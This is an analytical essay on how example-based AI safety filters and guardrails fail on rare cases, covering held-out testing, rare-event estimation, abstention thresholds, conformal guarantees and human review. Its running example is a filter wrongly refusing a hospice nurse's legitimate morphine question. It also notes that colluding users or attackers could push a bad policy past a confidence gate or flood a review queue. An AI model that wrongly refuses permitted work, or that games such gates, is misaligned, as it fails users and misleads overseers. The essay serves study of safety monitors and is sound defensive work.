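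For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 700 reported incidents, kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved, and wrote a corrected version of each. They then tested ten moderation systems, which each caught between 7 and 52 of the 68 bad conversations. The system that caught 52 also flagged 35 of the corrected versions, while the two that caught only 7 and 8 flagged none of them. Azure AI Content Safety did better than most on balance, catching 33 with one false alarm.

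Many of these misses were not failures on rare cases. Misinformation was the most common problem in the incidents, and a filter for hateful or violent text is unlikely to detect a false claim. The categories a filter covers may therefore differ from the ways a chatbot fails. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection of incidents as a quantitative benchmark. The collection also leaves out any failure that nobody noticed or reported.

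General-purpose language models did much better. GPT-4o, for example, caught 61 of the conversations and flagged five corrected ones. But its instructions listed categories of harm that the researchers had derived from the same incidents, which gave it an advantage on this test.

### When test cases and exemplars share a source

Exemplar libraries are particularly prone to this last problem because operators often put most of their labelled cases in the library and keep the rest for testing. Any kind of situation missing from the original collection will then be missing from both the library and the test. The test measures how well the mechanism recognises kinds of situation that its builders already knew about. Class-RAG, for instance, scored perfectly on prompts from its library's own dataset but little better than chance on I2P++.

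A random split is less misleading if the collection is a random sample of live traffic. The test will then contain unseen kinds of cases about as often as live traffic does, at a rate given by the missing mass. The average score still combines them with familiar cases, but the operator can separate them afterwards. A random split of a curated library, or of one built from reports, doesn't have this advantage.

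Paraphrases make the problem worse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used results from one set of harmful queries to predict a model's worst behaviour on "unseen" ones. The data contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, and 30% of the rewordings were randomly assigned to the first set. Nearly every unseen query therefore had another version in that set (the chance of having none is about 0.7²⁴, or 0.02%). The predictions were accurate, but they show only that the method works for new wordings of familiar queries. A library of generated variants will have the same flaw if the operator splits the variants at random.

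### Holding out whole kinds

In a better test, reviewers sort the cases into kinds. The operator then removes every stored example of one kind from the library, including paraphrases and generated variants, and tests the mechanism on cases of that kind. Repeating this for many kinds gives an error rate for cases without a precedent. Islam and Surdeanu did something similar when they deleted risk topics from a classifier's training data, and Kaur recommends reporting results on types of attack held out in this way.

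The operator can then put back one exemplar of each kind, then two, then five, and run the test again each time. This measures how much the first exemplar helps, which is the main point on which optimists and pessimists about stored examples disagree. Testing written rules and a trained classifier on the same cases would show whether they do better. The classifier's training data must also leave out the kind of case being tested, or the comparison will favour the classifier.

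The results should be broken down by how many exemplars of the same kind the library holds, with enough test cases on every line. This example uses the traffic shares from the earlier Zipf illustration for a library of 50,000 cases, but the error rates are invented:

| Exemplars of the same kind | Share of traffic | Cases tested | Wrong | Wrong and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 400 | 30% | 25% |
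| One | 8% | 400 | 20% | 15% |
| Two or more | 75% | 400 | 4% | 3% |

Overall accuracy is 90.3% when each line is weighted by its share of traffic, but 7.7% of all decisions are silent failures, and about 70% of those come from the quarter of traffic with at most one exemplar. The operator should count unflagged errors separately on each line, since abstention may help common kinds more than rare ones.

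It also helps to report accuracy by distance to the nearest exemplar, which a computer can measure without anyone sorting the cases into kinds. But the count of exemplars of each kind is still needed, because a table based on distance alone would group the nurse's question with the best-covered cases. Cases that are close to an exemplar but have none of their own kind belong on a separate line, because false matches will occur among them.

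This protocol can still miss failures. An operator can hold out only kinds of situations that somebody has already collected, and these are probably less strange than the ones nobody has. The training data for the embedding model and the language model may also have included the held-out kind, which would make it easier to handle than a truly new situation.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

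Some failures are too rare to show up in any test of practical size. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events that are almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur once enough people use a model. Several groups have therefore developed ways to estimate the rate of such failures from fewer samples.

Most of these methods deal with rare outputs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. Angell and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful queries. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random attempts.

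To estimate such rates cheaply, they used importance sampling. They drew responses from a less safe version of the model, which fails more often, and gave each failure a weight that corrects for this:

weight of a failure = its probability under the real model ÷ its probability under the less safe model

A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely under the less safe model as under the real one counts as a thousandth of a failure, and a harmless response counts as zero. The average of these values across the less safe model's responses estimates the real model's failure rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly testing the real model. The method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm. The less safe model must also be able to produce every failure that the real one can.

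Other methods replace some of these assumptions with different ones:

- Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), measured failures in blends of a model and a less safe variant, then extended the trend to the original model. They needed up to 30 times fewer samples, but they tested one small model and assumed that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line.
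- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sampled only from the original model. They periodically copied the unfinished responses that seemed most likely to end in failure and divided the statistical weight among the copies. The estimate is correct on average even if the guesses are poor, though poor guesses make it less precise.

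*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that some estimators need examples of the failure before they can start, and that finding these examples can be as hard as the original problem.

Each of these estimates applies to a particular prompt, and a small change in wording can change the estimate greatly. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, the estimated chance of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after a harmless-looking rewording.

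A library's failures are usually rare because the inputs that cause them are rare. A nearest-neighbour vote gives the same verdict on the nurse's question every time, so repeating the question reveals nothing new. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied this type of rarity by estimating how often random inputs would make small language models produce a particular word, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Some existing estimators often returned zero for the rarest words, while another tended to overestimate. The study also starts from a specified distribution of inputs, which matters more for a safety filter because an operator who could specify what the unseen kinds of request look like could write exemplars for them.

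Weighting is still useful for checking live traffic. Suppose a filter makes a million decisions a day, and 50,000 of them concern cases far from any exemplar. Reviewers could check one in 100 of those cases and one in 10,000 of the rest, for a total of 595 a day. Each error found would count as 100 errors in the first group and 10,000 in the second. This would give a good estimate of failures on cases that look unfamiliar, but it would be much worse at finding false matches like the nurse's, which look familiar. If the filter made 95 of those mistakes every day, reviewers would find one about every three and a half months.

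## Can the mechanism report that it has no good precedent?

Tests can't cover every rare kind of situation, so it is important that the mechanism can detect when its library has no suitable example and pass the case to a person.

The simplest detector is a similarity threshold, which makes the mechanism abstain if the nearest stored example is further away than a fixed limit. The moderation system CaseLaw works roughly this way.

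### Choosing the limit

An operator can use the library to choose the limit. For each stored case, the operator finds the distance to the nearest other stored case, then sets the limit so that 95% of these distances fall within it. If the library is a random sample of live traffic, about 5% of new cases will exceed the limit. This controls the number of reviews, but not the number of errors among the cases that pass.

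Suppose a filter makes 10,000 decisions a day, with the traffic shares and invented error rates from the earlier held-out test example. It gets 30% of cases wrong when the library has no exemplar of their kind, 20% when it has one, and 4% when it has more, for a total of 970 errors a day. The table shows what three limits might achieve, using invented figures for the share of each type of case they flag. It allows 55 seconds per review, about what Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* for people reviewing a guardrail's decisions.

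| Limit on distance | Flagged, no exemplar | Flagged, one exemplar | Flagged, two or more | Reviews a day | Errors caught | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 1% | 455 | 113 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 15% | 5% | 1,345 | 294 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 40% | 20% | 3,180 | 532 | 49 |

Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 takes about five reviews for each further error caught, and lowering it again to 0.3 takes about eight. Even the strictest limit lets 438 errors through. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile when

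chance of error × cost of a wrong decision > cost of a review

If one wrong decision is as bad as 20 reviews, reviewers should see every case with more than a 5% chance of error. Here, those are the 2,500 cases with at most one exemplar, and only those. A distance limit can only approximately separate them from the rest.

The table also overstates how well the threshold works, because it assumes that errors are equally common among flagged and unflagged cases of each type. The threshold relies on the same embedding that chose the exemplars. If that embedding places the hospice nurse's question about morphine at distance 0.1 from a poisoner's, the question falls within every limit in the table. A limit strict enough to catch it would also flag much of the ordinary traffic. A threshold can therefore detect a case that is far from every exemplar, but it will miss most false matches. Catching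 those requires a check that doesn't depend on the embedding, such as a second model that reads the exemplars, as in Joren and colleagues' sufficiency check or Choi and colleagues' relevance filter.

### A threshold that triggers no review

Huang and colleagues built a guardrail for AI agents that search the web and write research reports. It checks the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. Each check begins with a search of past decisions that keeps only those above a set similarity threshold. The search can return nothing, but the guardrail does not use an empty result as a warning.

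The guardrail asks a person to confirm its decision when its confidence falls below a cut-off, normally 0.5. The cut-off rises to 0.7 if a retrieved case was serious, if the previous stage found a serious problem, or if confidence is low. It rises to 0.8 after stronger warning signs, such as very high-risk keywords or problems that grow more severe from stage to stage. An empty search result does not raise the cut-off. Unless something else looks wrong, a request that resembles no stored case therefore gets the most lenient cut-off, and less scrutiny than one that resembles a known serious case. A designer could fix this by treating an empty result as a warning sign.

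Huang and colleagues tested the system on 828 research requests with five underlying models. They had chosen the cut-offs partly to send about 10% of requests to human review, and the actual share ranged from 5.4% to 11.4%. Reviewers overruled the guardrail only once or twice per run, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the guardrail was usually right even when unsure.

At the first stage, the guardrail missed 33% to 45% of risky requests, depending on the underlying model, but sent only two to eight of the 828 requests to a person. Unless the test contained very few risky requests, nearly all its misses were confident enough to avoid review. Reviewers spent most of their effort on web sources instead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail may miss new kinds of harm. Neither they nor CaseLaw report separate results for cases without a sufficiently similar precedent,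 so their results provide little evidence on how well distance detects novelty in a safety library.

### Requiring evidence before reusing a memory

A stored item can be close to the new case and still be a bad guide. The guardrail in *LiSA* (Google and Seoul National University, May 2026) therefore also takes into account how much evidence supports an item. It builds on a base guardrail, a language model that answers "allow" or "refuse", without changing that model. Users report some of its mistakes, and at the end of each day a larger model turns the reports into at most three broad policies. One of these policies allows people in confidential jobs to share general or public information.

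A broad policy may cover cases that deserve opposite verdicts, so the system groups similar past cases and looks for groups that contain both verdicts. For each one, it writes local rules that name the facts on which the two sides differ. In one group, it was acceptable to tell others that a friend had attended a lecture if the lecture was a public interfaith event, but not if a fringe group with radical beliefs had held it. If a group contained a permitted question from a nurse and a blocked one from a poisoner, the local rules could name the asker's role as the difference.

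The system uses a broad policy only if it passes a confidence gate. If s reports support the policy and c contradict it, then

confidence = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each level of reliability is after those reports, if every level from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand. The 5% quantile is a cautious estimate, because there is a 95% probability that the policy's true reliability is higher. With no contradictions, the formula simplifies to 0.05^(1/(s + 1)):

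| Confirmations, no contradictions | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

The calculation is the same as the bound for a clean test result, except that it counts one extra success. The default threshold is 0.55, so an uncontradicted policy passes after five confirmations, and a policy with one contradiction needs about seven. A simple success rate would give the same perfect score to an uncontradicted policy with one confirmation and one with twenty.

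Local rules skip the gate because they are meant to show the model that similar cases have had different verdicts. The model then reads the retrieved items and marks each as "apply", "skip", "override" or "uncertain" before it decides. If no broad policy passes the gate and the search returns no local rule, the base guardrail decides alone.

The researchers simulated five to ten days of use on three test sets, two about privacy and one about harmful agent tasks. They also repeated the simulation with 20% of the reported corrections flipped at random. These are the average F1 scores on separate test cases, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the base guardrail:

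| Memory | Correct feedback | 20% wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Raw past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Abstracted policies | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| *LiSA* | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Abstracted policies did better than raw cases when the feedback was correct, but lost the advantage when some of it was wrong. A false report stored as a raw case affects only its neighbours, while a policy drawn from it can affect many decisions. The gate limited this damage. With 20% wrong feedback, removing the gate lowered the full system's score to 0.854, and replacing it with one based on simple success rates gave 0.883. When the feedback was correct, the gate made almost no difference to the average, and the local rules mattered more.

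These scores are not split by rarity, so they don't show how the system handles kinds of cases it has seen once or never. The researchers kept all versions of a scenario on the same side of the split between learning and testing, which avoids the paraphrase problem. But the false reports in their test were independent of one another, whereas five users who share a misunderstanding, or five attackers working together, could supply all the confirmations a bad policy needs.

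The gate also takes a long time before it relies on a policy about a rare kind of case. By the earlier estimate, about 50,000 decisions may pass before five questions from hospice nurses arrive, and users may not report every mistake. Local rules can form faster, since one permitted and one blocked case can be enough to create one, but a single false report can lead to a rule just as quickly.

A new policy's initial support includes every report from the same day with the same correct verdict, even if the reports concern unrelated situations. Suppose the nurse and four other users report wrongful refusals on a day when nobody reports a wrongful permission. A policy based on the nurse's complaint could then pass the gate immediately, even though no other report concerned a case like hers.

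The fallback gives no warning either. When the base guardrail decides alone, it still answers "allow" or "refuse", and no one is told that the memory held nothing relevant. The fallback may also run less often than intended. The paper specifies no minimum similarity for retrieving a local rule, so once a few rules exist, the search may return one for almost any case.

### When abstaining hurts the worst group

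A more direct approach is to abstain whenever the mechanism's confidence in its verdict is low. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five tasks, including the waterbird and hair-colour tasks discussed earlier. In each, a misleading cue usually went along with the correct answer, and the model tended to do worst on the group of cases where it did not. As the models abstained more, the average accuracy of their remaining answers rose on all five tasks. The results for the worst group were much less even:

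| Task | Examples | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy with more abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | 202,599 | Gender | Fell |
| Toxicity of online comments | 448,000 | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| Waterbird or landbird | 11,788 | Background | Mixed |
| Fluid around the lung on X-rays | 156,848 | Medical support device | Mixed |
| Relation between two sentences | 412,349 | Negation words | Rose slowly |

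On the sentence task, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Jones and colleagues also found that the models did substantially worse on the worst group than hypothetical versions that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread their abstentions evenly across groups. A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

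They explain this with the margin of a prediction, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. If the system abstains whenever confidence is below t, it discards every prediction with a margin between −t and t. This leaves

accuracy of answers = P(margin ≥ t) / [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)]

Imagine that a group's margins form a bell curve. If its centre is above zero, most predictions are right, and raising t removes wrong answers proportionally faster than right ones. If its centre is below zero, the right answers disappear faster. This invented example uses bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

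| | Common kinds, 95% of traffic | Rare kinds, 5% of traffic | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the margins | 1.5 | −0.3 | |
| Accuracy without abstention | 93.3% | 38.2% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy with t = 1 | 99.1% | 28.6% | 97.4% |
| Answer rate with t = 1 | 69.8% | 33.9% | 68.0% |

When the system can abstain, the operator sees the overall accuracy of its answers rise from 90.6% to 97.4%, but accuracy on rare kinds of cases falls by almost ten points. Rare kinds' share of all wrong answers rises from a third to two-thirds. The system gives fewer wrong answers on rare kinds because it answers only a third of those cases, but the answers it does give are less likely to be correct than before.

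Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, a group's accuracy rises steadily as the model abstains more if it started at 50% or higher, and falls steadily if it started lower. The worst group in the hair-colour task started below 50%. Lopsided curves can behave differently. In the bird and X-ray tasks, the worst group started above 50%, and its accuracy rose and then fell.

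The harm largely disappeared when the groups had similar accuracy before any abstention. Jones and colleagues retrained the models with Group DRO to make accuracy more even across groups. More abstention then consistently raised the worst group's accuracy, about as fast as abstaining evenly across groups would have, though small gaps remained in the bird and X-ray tasks. But Group DRO needs group labels, which people can't supply for a kind of case they haven't noticed.

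The experiments used image and text classifiers, but the margin argument applies to any measure of confidence, including the share of a nearest-neighbour vote. If nearly all the stored examples closest to the nurse's request have the verdict "block", the filter will refuse her with high confidence. In the few similar cases where the filter gives the right verdict, the vote is likely to be close, so a confidence cut-off would remove those correct verdicts before the wrong ones.

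### What a statistical guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an operator has 999 reviewed cases that are not in the library. For each case, the operator calculates a score of one minus the filter's vote for the correct verdict. For a 95% guarantee, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. When a new case arrives, the filter scores both "allow" and "block" in the same way and keeps each verdict whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If exactly one verdict remains, the filter gives it. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person.

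On average, the set of remaining verdicts will include the correct one at least 95% of the time, however poor the filter is. This guarantee holds only if the reviewed cases and the new one come from the same source, so it no longer applies if traffic changes or an attacker picks the cases. The 95% is also an average over all cases, including those sent to a person. If the filter answers only half of all cases, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

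The average can also hide a group for which the method always fails. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. A patient wants a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them.

No useful method can give that guarantee without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. If a case will almost certainly never recur exactly, no amount of data on other cases can rule out a different outcome for that case. To cover every such possibility, a method that predicts a number would need ranges of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) calls this a trivial prediction set. For a filter, the trivial set contains both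 verdicts, so the case has to go to a person.

A weaker guarantee would cover only subgroups above a certain size. To keep the error rate at or below α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of traffic, it is enough to keep the overall error rate at or below αδ. A subgroup's errors are part of the total, so its error rate can be at most αδ/δ = α. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, this takes a 99.5% overall guarantee. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if it has to protect every possible subgroup of that size. With the same α, protecting subgroups as rare as one case in 10,000 would take a 99.9995% overall guarantee, and the operator would need about 200,000 reviewed cases to get a usable cut-off at all.

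A guarantee is easier to achieve for a limited set of subgroups, such as people who are similar to a given patient by some fixed measure. Barber and colleagues give a method for this, with a trade-off that depends on how complex the set of subgroups is. In a filter, though, the measure of similarity would probably come from the embedding, so the nurse's subgroup would consist mostly of people asking about overdoses.

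### Guarantees for rare classes

Another option is a separate cut-off for each class. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied this with plant identification, where an app shows the user a short list of possible species. For a 95% guarantee, a species needs at least 19 reviewed pictures. If it has fewer, its cut-off is infinite, so it appears on every list. A single cut-off for all species keeps the lists short but often omits rare plants, while separate cut-offs include them but can produce lists of hundreds of species. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) also reports that separate cut-offs are noisy for classes with few samples and often produce lists that are too long.

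As a compromise, Ding and colleagues propose dividing the model's probability for each species by how common the species is. If the model gives 60% to a plant that makes up 10% of pictures and 2% to one that makes up 0.1%, the ratios are 6 and 20. The rare plant now ranks higher and is more likely to stay on the list. This improves the balance between keeping lists short and including rare species, but the guarantee still holds only on average across pictures.

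*Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) presents a method that guarantees average coverage across classes, where coverage is how often the prediction set contains the right answer. A rare class therefore counts as much as a common one, but coverage can still be low for a few classes if it is high enough for others. The method assumes zero coverage for any class with no reviewed examples. If such classes carry more than 5% of the total weight, it can guarantee 95% coverage only by including every possible answer in the set.

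That would be a severe problem for a safety filter. In the earlier Zipf example, a random sample of 50,000 cases contained only about 12,700 of the 50,000 kinds. If the operator calibrated on a sample like that and weighted all kinds equally, about 75% of the weight would belong to missing kinds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let the operator reduce the weight of missing kinds after seeing which ones appear. This makes the sets useful again, but the guarantee no longer covers the missing kinds.

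Separate cut-offs are also harder to apply in a filter than in plant identification. A plant identifier outputs the species, but a filter outputs "allow" or "block" without identifying the kind of situation. To apply a separate cut-off for clinicians' questions about dosage, the filter would first have to recognise that the nurse's question is one.

### Who decides after an abstention

Passing a case on helps only if the next decision-maker is better at that kind of case. Reviewers are not always right, so the earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile becomes

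(filter's error rate − reviewer's error rate) × cost of a wrong decision > cost of a review

The filter's and the reviewer's error rates must both be measured on the cases that the filter passes on. If a wrong decision again costs 20 times as much as a review, the reviewer's error rate has to be more than five percentage points lower than the filter's to justify the review. If the filter gets 30% of these cases wrong, a reviewer who gets 10% wrong is well worth the cost, but one who gets 28% wrong isn't.

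A fallback to another language model may have the same gap as the first, since the two could be trained on similar data. Human reviewers can share the gap too, especially if they work from the same information as the filter. In Huang and colleagues' system, the reviewer sees the guardrail's classification and can ask for similar cases from its memory. Reviewers rarely disagree with the guardrail, which may mean that it was right or that its classification influenced them. To tell these apart, an operator could have some reviewers decide without seeing the classification.

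Reviewer capacity also limits how many cases a filter can pass on. At 55 seconds per case, one person can review about 460 cases in seven hours. A filter that makes a million decisions a day and passes on 1% of them needs about 22 reviewers. If it passed on the 17% that have no precedent in the Zipf example, it would need about 370. Unusual medical or legal questions would probably take longer than 55 seconds. An attacker could also fill the queue with strange but harmless requests.

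The operator also has to decide what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. If the system automatically allows it and keeps no record, the failure is still silent. Refusing it and telling the nurse that it is awaiting review at least gives the nurse a reason to try elsewhere.

The choice of reviewer may matter most for cases like hers. A moderator without medical training would see the same alarming words that the filter detected, and a list of similar cases would be mostly blocked overdose questions. A pharmacist would be more likely to recognise an ordinary question about palliative care, or would at least know what to ask her.
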